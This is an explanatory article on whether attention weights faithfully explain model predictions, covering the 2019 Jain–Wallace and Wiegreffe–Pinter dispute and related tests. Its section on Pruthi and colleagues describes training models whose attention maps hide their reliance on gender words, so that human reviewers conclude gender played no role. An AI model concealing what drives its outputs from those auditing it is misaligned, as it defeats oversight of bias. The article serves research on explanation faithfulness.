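# Attention Weights as Explanations: Faithfulness, Aggregation over Time and Variables, and Validation

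## What attention weights are and what they are said to explain

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines a set of vectors into one by taking a weighted sum. The network computes new weights for every input. These attention weights are non-negative and sum to one over the items they cover, which might be the words of a sentence or the hours in a week of electricity readings. Attention came into wide use through machine translation in the mid-2010s and is now the central component of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models and many forecasting models.

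Each item gets its own weight, so people often plot the weights as a heat map and read the bright cells as the parts of the input that drove the prediction. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether the weights support that reading. Multivariate time series, which track several variables over time, add another difficulty because a weight may apply to a time step, a variable, or a vector that already mixes the two.

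### Scores, softmax and a weighted sum

The computation starts from a vector called the query, which represents whatever the network is working out at that point, such as the next word of a translation or the next hour's electricity demand. Every item $j$ has two vectors of its own, a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. A score function compares the query with each key and returns a score $e_j$, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the weights multiply the value vectors:

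$$a_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_l \exp(e_l)}, \qquad c = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The result $c$ is the context vector, which the rest of the network uses to produce its output.

Take a model that looks back over three hours and gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. If the value vectors are (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2), the context vector is

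$$0.090\,(4,0) + 0.245\,(2,2) + 0.665\,(0,2) = (0.85,\ 1.82)$$

An item's weight depends on the other items' scores as well as its own. If the third score rises from 2 to 3, the first hour's weight drops from 0.090 to 0.042, although nothing about the first hour has changed. Whether a weight is high also depends on the number of items. A weight of 0.09 is well below an even share among three hours but about twice an even share among twenty-four.

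### One attention layer over a recurrent network

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added this mechanism to a translation model built on recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a hidden state, a vector that carries information from previous items. Earlier translation models compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the hidden state for every source word and used an attention layer to weight those states anew for each word of the translation. A small neural network computes the scores, and the hidden states serve as value vectors, so the context vector for output word $i$ is $c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$.

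The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ multiplies the hidden state $h_j$, not the $j$-th word itself. The encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues runs one recurrent network forwards and another backwards and joins their states, so every $h_j$ holds information about the whole sentence, mostly from the words near position $j$. In a forecasting model that reads only forwards, the hidden state at step 10 can still carry information from steps 1 to 9. A weight of 0.6 on step 10 is therefore the share given to that hidden state, which combines the measurement taken at step 10 with any information kept from earlier steps.

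### Self-attention, heads and layers

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrent network altogether. In their transformer, the positions of a sequence exchange information through self-attention: every position supplies a query, a key and a value vector, each a learned linear transformation of that position's current hidden state. With the queries, keys and value vectors stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is

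$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$, since very large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient. Row $i$ of the softmax matrix holds the weights that position $i$ gives to every position, so a sequence of $n$ steps yields $n \times n$ weights. A model that predicts the future from the past also needs a mask. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes the usual one, which sets the scores of later time points to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are zero.

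The original transformer runs eight of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned transformations. The model joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Its encoder stacks six layers, each consisting of multi-head self-attention followed by a small feed-forward network that processes every position separately. A residual connection around each of these two parts adds the part's input to its output. A position's own hidden state therefore reaches the next layer by addition, regardless of the attention weights. From the second layer on, the value vectors also come from hidden states that already combine information from several positions.

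A model with six layers of eight heads each, applied to a window of thirty time steps, produces 48 matrices of 900 weights each, or 43,200 weights for one input (a mask sets nearly half of them to zero). Reducing these to a heat map with thirty cells requires an aggregation rule, which turns many attention weights into fewer scores. The map therefore depends on the rule as well as on the model.

### Time series, windows and lags

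A multivariate time series records several variables at successive times. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to imitate a slow physical simulation of severe reactor accidents. At each time step, the model receives ten continuous variables, such as pressures, temperatures and water levels, and ten on/off indicators for safety systems and operators' actions. It forecasts the continuous variables one step ahead.

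The window is the stretch of past data that enters the model. Jeong and colleagues set it to 3, 10 or 30 steps. At their finest resolution of five minutes, 30 steps cover two and a half hours. A lag is the number of steps between a past step and the forecast time, so the newest step in a 30-step window has lag 1 and the oldest has lag 30. The 30-step window holds 600 input numbers.

How a model groups those 600 numbers into vectors determines what its attention weights can refer to. Jeong and colleagues put all 20 readings of one moment into a single vector, so their weights run over time steps. We write such a time weight as $\alpha$. If lag 4 gets a large weight, the weight alone does not show whether the pressure, the water level or a pump signal was responsible. According to *TimeSAE* (2026), the forecasting model iTransformer instead turns the whole history of each variable into one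 vector, so its attention weights run over variables. We write such a variable weight as $\beta$. A large one does not show which part of the window mattered. *CVTA* (2026), a model for series with irregular measurement times, also weights variables. It uses a convex combination, the kind of weighted sum described above, with non-negative weights that add up to one.

### Three claims a reader may make from a heat map

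People read attention weights as explanations partly because the model already computes them to make its prediction, so no extra work is needed. The weights also look like a list of importances, with one number per item and a fixed total. Bahdanau and colleagues already took their plots to show which source words mattered more for each word of the translation, and Vaswani and colleagues named more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of self-attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) attributes the appeal to attention's explicit word-to-word maps, which looked somewhat like human reading, whereas nobody could read a recurrent network's hidden states. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) still calls each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector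 is", although Jain and Wallace had reported in 2019 that very different weights could yield nearly the same prediction.

"Important" is the word that causes the trouble, because a person who points at a bright cell may mean any of three things:

1. **The share claim.** In this weighted sum, this item's value vector received this share.
2. **The influence claim.** This input drove the model's output.
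3. **The causal claim.** This variable drives the outcome in the world.

The share claim is true by construction, so it needs no testing beyond checking that the code is correct and that the plot shows the raw weights of one head in one layer.

The influence claim is about the whole trained model, from raw inputs to final output. It treats the weights as an attribution, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines as a division of the credit for one prediction among the input features. The paper points out that every attribution method needs a reference against which to compare the prediction. Attention weights do not include one, because the softmax compares the items of one input with each other and does not compare the prediction with the one the model would have made if an item had been missing.

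An electricity forecast shows how far apart the share claim and the influence claim can be. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) studied a model that predicts Panama's demand for the next 24 hours. The model uses a summary of the past week's demand as the query and attends to the 24 hours being forecast, each described by its weather and by calendar data such as holidays. The hour with the largest weight did not reliably mark where the model placed the day's peak. Over 31 test days, the forecast's peak missed the true peak by a median of 0 hours and matched it exactly on about half the days, while the most-attended hour missed by a median of 5 hours and never matched it.

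Still, the weights' profile over the day was much the same from one test day to the next, and it went nearly flat when Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather inputs with their averages, so the weights are not noise and do depend on the weather. They did not intervene to test whether the weights at particular hours affect the forecast. Their results refute one specific reading of the weights, on one month of data. Another result seems to count just as strongly against casual readings of heat maps. When they trained the model three times from different random starting points, the forecasts' median error stayed at 0 hours each time, while the most-attended hour missed by 4.5, 6 and 1 hours.

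Evidence that an attention layer is useful does not show that its weights explain the model's output either. In the reactor model, replacing the layer that weights time steps with a simpler readout of the last step cut the median $R^2$, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, from 0.919 to 0.461. The layer clearly helps the forecast, but its weights could still be a poor guide to which steps mattered on a given day.

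The causal claim goes further, because it is about what influences the outcome, not just the model's prediction. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) uses small artificial systems to show that a feature can influence the prediction without influencing the outcome, and the reverse. In one system, the outcome causes a feature. A standard attribution method ranks that feature high because it predicts the outcome well, but changing it would not change the outcome. Similarly, a thermometer reading is a good indicator of fever, but warming the thermometer does not cause one. In another system, a first variable affects a second, which affects the outcome. The attribution method gives the first variable little importance, because a model that already has the second gains almost nothing from it, but manipulating the first would change the outcome considerably. Even Granger causality is about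 forecasting, since it holds when the past of one series improves the forecast of another beyond what the remaining past data provide.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of the argument over attention concerns the influence claim. It depends on a distinction that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws between the faithfulness and the plausibility of explanations in general. An explanation can have either property without the other. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader.

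Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate a plausible but unfaithful explanation with an invented system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The example is artificial, but it shows that better decisions by users do not prove that a heat map is faithful, although heat maps are often defended this way. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one.

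A heat map can also highlight something a person would not consider a reason for the prediction and still correctly show what the model used. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an image classifier that recognised horses very well. They made heat maps by passing the prediction score backwards through the model, not from attention. For some horse pictures, the map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a small line of text found on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

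The horse-tag explanation is credible because the cutting and pasting changed the classifier's predictions. A bright patch over the tag would have been weak evidence on its own, as an experiment in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) shows. They trained classifiers on pictures of cats and dogs using three versions of the data. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Classifiers trained on the first version did rely on the watermark, and their accuracy fell when it no longer helped to distinguish dogs from cats. But all five attribution methods tested highlighted the watermark in test pictures, whichever version the classifier had been trained on, and the maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

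Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs proof, and that such models should face the same tests as any other. This applies to attention, which designers often present as interpretable from the start because it is part of the model and not an analysis added afterwards.

### What evidence the influence claim needs

"What actually produced the output" is too vague to test. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, replace it with two conditions. First one fixes a model, a set of interventions (deliberate changes to inputs or to internal quantities) and a tolerance $\xi$. An attribution is then faithful if it meets both of these:

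- **Agreement.** The scores predict what the interventions do to the output. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change that the scores imply and $\Delta$ the change one observes on running the altered model or input, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$.
- **Validity.** The interventions produce inputs or internal states of a kind that the model's training covered.

Suppose a model forecasts a demand of 520 megawatts, and an attribution credits 30 of them to the reading at lag 1 and 5 to the reading at lag 24. Removing the reading at lag 24 lowers the forecast by 6 megawatts, which matches the attribution within a tolerance of 2. When that reading is restored and the one at lag 1 is removed, the forecast falls by only 3 megawatts instead of 30, so the attribution fails the test even if it looked sensible.

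Such a test can't be applied directly to attention weights, because weights of 0.6 and 0.1 are not in megawatts and don't imply any particular change in the output without a rule for converting them. Researchers mostly test something weaker. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that the prevailing criterion is that changing the inputs with high scores should move the output more than changing those with low scores. This checks the order of the scores but not their sizes. A heat map that passes supports the claim that lag 1 mattered more than lag 24, but not that it mattered six times as much.

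Validity is easier to overlook, and time series make it hard to satisfy, because neighbouring readings tend to move together. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* gives an example that works well with numbers. Let a process produce two successive readings that are always equal, $x_2 = x_1$, and consider two models:

$$f(x) = x_2, \qquad g(x) = x_2 + 5\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

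On every input the process can produce, the bracket is zero and the two models give the same forecast. If both readings are 10, both forecasts are 10. If we test the influence of $x_1$ by setting it to 0, the first model still returns 10, but the second returns 60. The test therefore shows a large influence of $x_1$ in the second model, even though that model's forecasts on real data always match those of a model that ignores $x_1$.

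An engineer who worries about a broken sensor would want to know that $g$ uses $x_1$, and a broken sensor is the right case to test for that purpose. But for someone who wants to know what drove last Tuesday's forecast, the test shows only how the model extrapolates to an input that could not have occurred.

Madsen and colleagues deal with the problem by hiding random parts of the input throughout training. The model learns to handle missing items, so removing one later is a valid test. Their group, Guide Labs, builds models this way, so the definition favours its own products. The test is less valid for forecasting models trained without missing values. Zero usually stands in for a missing value, but it may be an ordinary reading for one variable and an impossible one for another. In a pump's on/off signal, for example, zero means the pump is off.

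The condition also applies to edits of a model's internal quantities. Madsen and colleagues ask that the new value stay within the range the model has produced on real data or encountered in training. An attention weight is an internal quantity, so a researcher who sets one to zero to test its effect has to consider whether the model ever operated in that state.

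## The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

By the late 2010s, researchers working on text models regularly published attention heat maps to show which words a model had used. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation* and concluded that the weights of standard attention layers mostly do not explain predictions. Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these experiments could not support so broad a conclusion.

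Both papers studied small recurrent text classifiers, largely on the same data, and they disagree mainly about what the results prove. Many forecasting models also have one attention layer over the hidden states of a recurrent network, so the same questions arise when someone interprets their attention weights over time steps instead of words.

### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

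Jain and Wallace used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions and has gates that control what its hidden state keeps. They trained it on seven two-way classification tasks. In IMDb the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, in 20 Newsgroups it separates posts about baseball from posts about hockey, and in Diabetes it identifies whether a hospital discharge summary describes a diabetic patient. They also used several question-answering datasets and SNLI, in which the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The average length of the classification texts ranges from 19 words in SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, to about 2,000 in the hospital data.

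Jain and Wallace expected that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should broadly agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

For the first comparison, they used two measures. One was the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. They computed it with the attention weights held fixed, so it measures a word's effect at the attention level shown in the heat map. The other was leave-one-out, in which they deleted a word, ran the model again and recorded how far the prediction moved.

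They then ranked the words of each text by weight and by each measure, and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

On IMDb, the mean $\tau$ between attention weights and gradients was 0.37. Leaving ties aside, this means the two rankings agree on a little over two thirds of word pairs, where unrelated rankings would agree on half. On 20 Newsgroups, $\tau$ was only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes, barely better than chance. With leave-one-out scores in place of gradients, $\tau$ was slightly lower on IMDb, at 0.30 and 0.31, and was 0.05 and 0.14 on 20 Newsgroups.

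Jain and Wallace also replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that computes each word's vector from that word alone. The correlation with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks, but reached only 0.48 on questions about CNN news stories and 0.53 to 0.59 on SNLI. This is probably the most informative comparison in the paper, because only the encoder changes. It suggests that the weaker correlation with the LSTM comes from its hidden states, which mix in information from other words. The hidden state at "waste" can carry information from the rest of a review, but a heat map shows its weight on "waste" alone.

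They admitted that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are ground truth about a model. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which lowers $\tau$. But the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which still agreed with each other better than either did with attention, typically by more than 0.2 (SNLI was an exception). This answers the objection reasonably well, though the weights and the other measures may still agree on the top few words, which are the only ones most readers of a heat map look at.

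### Shuffled weights and very different weights

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace changed only the weights and left the hidden states alone. They first shuffled each text's weights among its words at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was small in many texts, even where one word had originally received a large share of the weight. In one negative film review, "waste" had a large weight, and the predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

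A shuffle is a blunt instrument, so they also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction alone. If $\alpha$ stands for the original weights and $\tilde\alpha$ for the alternative, the problem for one alternative is

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

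Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. With two classes, it is the change in the probability of either class. They set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 when they are identical and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when no item has weight in both. For example, if three words have weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, swapping the first and last weights gives a JSD of 0.31, and the heat map highlights a different word.

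For many texts, the search found alternatives close to the maximum of 0.69. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a map that highlights either is misleading.

The diabetes dataset was an exception. When the model classified a discharge summary as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal, and the search for alternative weights found only ones that resembled the original. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words, when present, almost determine the prediction, so moving weight off them changes it sharply. Summaries for patients without diabetes contain no such words, and there the search found very different weights that left the prediction unchanged, as it had on the other datasets. A heat map from the same model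 may therefore deserve some trust for positive predictions but very little for negative ones. A forecasting model that detects rare events with distinctive signs could well behave the same way.

The paper's closing discussion is more careful than its title, acknowledging that the attention layer itself might never have produced the alternative weights and that a prediction may have more than one good explanation. Both points became central to the reply.

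### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their argument as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the discussion that followed. In their later paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter use Jain and Wallace's code, data splits and settings, and reproduce their results before disputing what those results imply.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first objects that attention weights are not a free-standing part of the model. The attention layer computes them from the hidden states and is trained together with the rest of the model. Overwriting the attention weights of a finished model separately for each text therefore does not show that any trained model would produce those weights, or that anyone would ever see the resulting heat map.

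The second is that an explanation need not be the only one. In their words, people use attention scores as "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". An average IMDb review has 179 weights, which the model reduces to a single number, so unsurprisingly many combinations of weights give the same result.

In a toy question-answering example, one sentence says that John travelled to the garden, another says that Sandra did, and the question is where Sandra is. The original attention weights favour the word "garden" in the sentence about Sandra, while the adversarial weights favour it in the sentence about John. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes this as a shift to a word irrelevant to the question. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the search found another copy of the right answer, which is hardly strange behaviour. Both descriptions are accurate, but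 only Chaszczewicz's counts against the heat map as an explanation.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

The reply proposes four tests for models with attention. The table gives F1 scores for three of them. An F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Word-level network, uniform | Word-level network, own weights | Word-level network, LSTM's weights | Word-level network, adversary's weights |
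|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the model with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On Diabetes the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, but on AG News, a set of world and business articles, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model does as well without learned weights, there is little point in asking whether those weights explain anything. As Wiegreffe and Pinter put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped the two news datasets from the remaining tests and kept SST as a borderline case.

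20 Newsgroups is one of the two datasets, so this weakens one of the other side's most striking results, the correlations of 0.08 and 0.13 found there. The 0.37 correlation on IMDb is unaffected, because attention helps the model somewhat on that dataset.

The test takes little compute and should be routine. It can only rule out a heat map as an explanation, because an attention layer may be useful even when its weights are uninformative.

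They then trained the model eight times with different random seeds and measured how much the attention weights varied. If ordinary retraining moves the weights as far as an adversarial search does, the adversarial result is less remarkable. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a lot for the non-diabetic patients, and the reply concludes that the extreme alternatives found for those patients are unremarkable.

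The same finding can also worry a user. If the model had been trained from another seed, a doctor could have seen a quite different map for the same non-diabetic patient, much as the most-attended hour in Akamatsu and Yamanaka's electricity model changed between runs. Both maps could be faithful, because two trained models can rely on different words, but the doctor would then be learning about one training run rather than the disease.

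The third test measures whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and combined its outputs using fixed weights from elsewhere during both training and testing. On the Diabetes dataset, the network scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a model trained to be adversarial (the fourth test).

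The order is the same on IMDb and SST, except that the adversary's weights do worse than uniform ones there. On Anemia, the adversary's weights guide the network as well as the LSTM's do. The reply attributes this to the dataset's many positive cases and handful of highly predictive words, which limited how far the adversary's weights could diverge from the LSTM's.

These results show convincingly that trained weights are not arbitrary, because the words with high weights help with the task even for a model that has no access to context. The results do not establish whether the weights explain the LSTM's predictions, since a word can be useful for recognising diabetes in general without having influenced the model's prediction for a particular patient.

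The adversarial model's Diabetes result is also harder to interpret, because its weights came from a worse classifier. At the setting used for this test, the model itself had an F1 of only 0.690 on Diabetes, well below the ordinary model's 0.775. The comparison is cleaner on IMDb, where the adversarial model scored 0.905 but the word-level network guided by its weights scored only 0.700.

**A trained adversary.** The fourth test answers their own first objection. Instead of overwriting weights text by text, they trained a complete second model $a$ to copy the predictions of the ordinary model $b$ while using different weights. For each text the loss is

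$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Training minimizes this quantity. The first term penalizes differences in predictions, and the second rewards differences in attention weights, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. The same parameters now have to work for every text, which removes most of the freedom that the text-by-text search had.

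Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such adversaries on all four remaining datasets. The adversaries' attention weights differed from the original model's by a JSD of 0.4 or more on average, which is larger than the difference produced by the swap in the three-word example above, with no real loss of F1. They stress that the text-by-text search exaggerates the effect. For one phrase from an IMDb review, that search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while their trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1.

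Their full results support their position less strongly than this summary suggests. When they raised $\lambda$ on IMDb, the JSD reached 0.691, practically the maximum, but F1 fell only from the ordinary model's 0.902 to 0.888. At the same JSD on Diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to about 0.64. The learned weights were therefore nearly dispensable on IMDb but hard to replace on Diabetes, which agrees with the uniform-weight test and with the exception that Jain and Wallace had found.

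"Attention is not not Explanation" accepts the correlation experiments as convincing and does not contest them. It also confirms that adversarial attention weights exist for LSTM models on some tasks, and it cautions anyone who looks to attention weights for the one true, faithful explanation of a prediction.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Neither paper had looked at deliberate deception. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, agreed with the first objection to Jain and Wallace: a model never produces the weights that someone writes into it afterwards, so nobody would rely on them. They therefore trained models whose real weights mislead. They listed words that the model should appear to ignore, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training loss:

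$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - s)$$

Here $s$ is the total attention weight on the listed words. The logarithm contributes 0.01 when $s$ is 0.01 and 0.69 when $s$ is 0.5, and it grows without limit as $s$ approaches 1. The penalty depends only on the weights, so it does not discourage the model from using the words.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed many of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender would strongly predict the label. The LSTM reached 96.4% accuracy with the gender words and 93.3% without them. The penalty reduced the share of attention weight on gender words from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

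In a second task, the pronouns determined the correct answer. A model without access to them got 63.3% right, but the penalised model got 100% right with almost no attention weight on the pronouns.

The method sometimes reduced accuracy. In a sentiment task with added irrelevant sentences, the film review was the only useful part of the input. The LSTM's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to 60.6% as its attention weight on the review fell. BERT, a much larger pretrained transformer, stayed near 91% accuracy while its average weight on the review fell from 59% to less than 0.01%.

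The point is clearer in tasks with a known right answer, such as reversing a sequence, where a model has to copy each output item from exactly one input item. An ordinary model put 94.1% of its attention weight on the correct input item. A penalised model put 0.01% there and still got 99.8% of the output items right. A model with uniform weights got only 88.1% right, so the penalised model's attention layer was still useful, although its weights no longer showed where each item came from.

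Pruthi and colleagues also tested how the gender information reached the classifier. When they set the pronouns' attention weights to zero in the penalised LSTM, it still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, so the recurrent network must have copied the information into the hidden states of other words. In the same test, the accuracy of a model with no recurrent network fell to about 50%. That model could not copy the information to other words, and training had made the pronouns' vectors longer to compensate for their tiny weights.

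In a small human study, three graduate students saw 50 biographies for each of three models, with words highlighted according to attention, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of predictions when they saw the ordinary model's weights, and none when they saw the penalised weights.

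Pruthi and colleagues' third model was an adversary trained as in Wiegreffe and Pinter. No student answered yes for this model either, but the students did not trust it. They rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions on a scale from 1 to 4, giving the adversary 1.00, the ordinary weights 3.00 and the penalised weights 2.67. The adversary usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, which looked odd, while the penalised model still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine".

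Three students is a small sample, though they agreed almost perfectly, and the accuracy results do not depend on them. The study shows that an attention map with no weight on a forbidden variable does not prove that the model ignores it, at least when the builder had a reason to hide its use. The study does not show that ordinary training produces deceptive maps, and Pruthi and colleagues call the value of ordinary attention weights an open question.

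### Which findings held up

The low correlations are valid measurements, but they prove less than both sides assumed in 2019. Neely and colleagues compared several popular attribution methods, including attention, in 2021 and found little agreement among them. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), reports that Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods should not be used as a test at all, because such a test assumes that one of the methods is right. Chaszczewicz makes the same point.

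That goes a little too far here. A disagreement between attention and gradients does not show what is at fault, but their correlation jumps when an encoder that processes each word separately replaces the LSTM. The obvious candidate explanation is that the LSTM's hidden states mix information from different words.

The claim that shuffling attention weights hardly matters held up only in part. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) repeated the experiment on the same classification datasets and measured the change in F1 on a 100-point scale. Shuffling lowered the F1 of a standard LSTM by 5.0 points on SST and 3.9 on AG News, but by 13.4 on IMDb and 22.4 on Anemia. On Diabetes, any change to the weights reduced F1 to zero. These results are compatible with those of Jain and Wallace, who reported changes for individual texts. The predictions for a great many texts hardly change,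 but enough of the others switch to the wrong class to lower F1 sharply.

The same experiments support the objection that attention weights can't be separated from the rest of the network. F1 fell by 10.0 points when Tutek and Šnajder replaced the learned weights of a finished IMDb model with uniform ones, but by only 2.3 when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model with uniform weights from the start. The rest of the network adapts during training to whatever weights it gets, so overwriting them afterwards measures how much that particular network depends on its weights, while retraining measures how much the task requires learned weights. The first measurement is more relevant to a heat map of an existing model, even though the reply treats overwriting as the weaker method.

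Tutek and Šnajder also found a reason why the predictions for some texts hardly change when the attention weights do. They fed each hidden state to the output layer on its own, and most gave nearly the final prediction. On AG News the average probability was 0.89. If nearly every hidden state leads to the same prediction, shifting attention among them makes little difference.

Extra LSTM layers made this worse. With three layers, shuffling lowered F1 by only 1.4 points on IMDb and not at all on 20 Newsgroups. The paper describes these results as preliminary, but they suggest that the problem isn't limited to very small models. Penalising hidden states that drift far from their input word helped. With the penalty, the same shuffle lowered the single-layer IMDb model's F1 by 43.3 points, while the penalty itself lowered the model's normal F1 by only about one point.

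Tutek and Šnajder object that the adversary is trained to copy the first model's predictions, including its mistakes, and that a model that has to make the same mistakes will tend to exploit the same patterns in the data. The test may therefore understate how much an equally good model's attention weights could differ from the first model's.

The most favourable later evidence comes from Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They ranked the hidden states of each text by attention weight, pooled those of equal rank across the test set, and estimated how much information each pool held about the model's output. For a bidirectional LSTM with the score function of Bahdanau and colleagues, pools with higher attention weights tended to be more informative, with an average $\tau$ of 0.92. The scaled dot product,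 which transformers use, averaged only 0.45 across three kinds of encoder.

When Wen and colleagues trained adversaries with the loss given above, $\tau$ fell by at most 0.09, which they take as a sign of robustness. But the adversary's weights fall on different positions from the original's, and both sets of positions apparently have informative hidden states. We would expect this if the answer is available at many positions, as Tutek and Šnajder found. A large weight then marks a position where the model read off the answer, which may not be the position of the word that supplied it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the hidden states but not the input. Because they pool over the test set, their results also cannot establish that any single map is reliable.

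### Where the definition of explanation decides

Whether an explanation must be exclusive depends on what it is for. If it only has to be a plausible account of a prediction, more than one account can be acceptable, and Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the alternatives refute nothing. In that case they would want human judges, whom Jain and Wallace did not consult. If the explanation has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the demand for exclusivity. When a model gives the same prediction under many different sets of weights, the weights do not show how it uses its inputs.

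In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) report that attention gives more faithful explanations on some tasks and datasets than on others. They advise against any "one-size-fits-all stance".

Someone who makes the influence claim cannot defend it by saying that attention is "an explanation, not the explanation", because that defence works only for plausibility. But faithfulness concerns one model at a time. A trained adversary is a separate model that may work differently inside, so its weights alone do not show that the first model's weights are unfaithful. Overwriting the weights in the same model gives more direct evidence, provided the model can still sensibly run with the altered weights. Ju and colleagues, cited by Bibal and colleagues, deny that it can, because they think a network with overwritten weights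 no longer counts as a trained model.

### How later work treats the dispute

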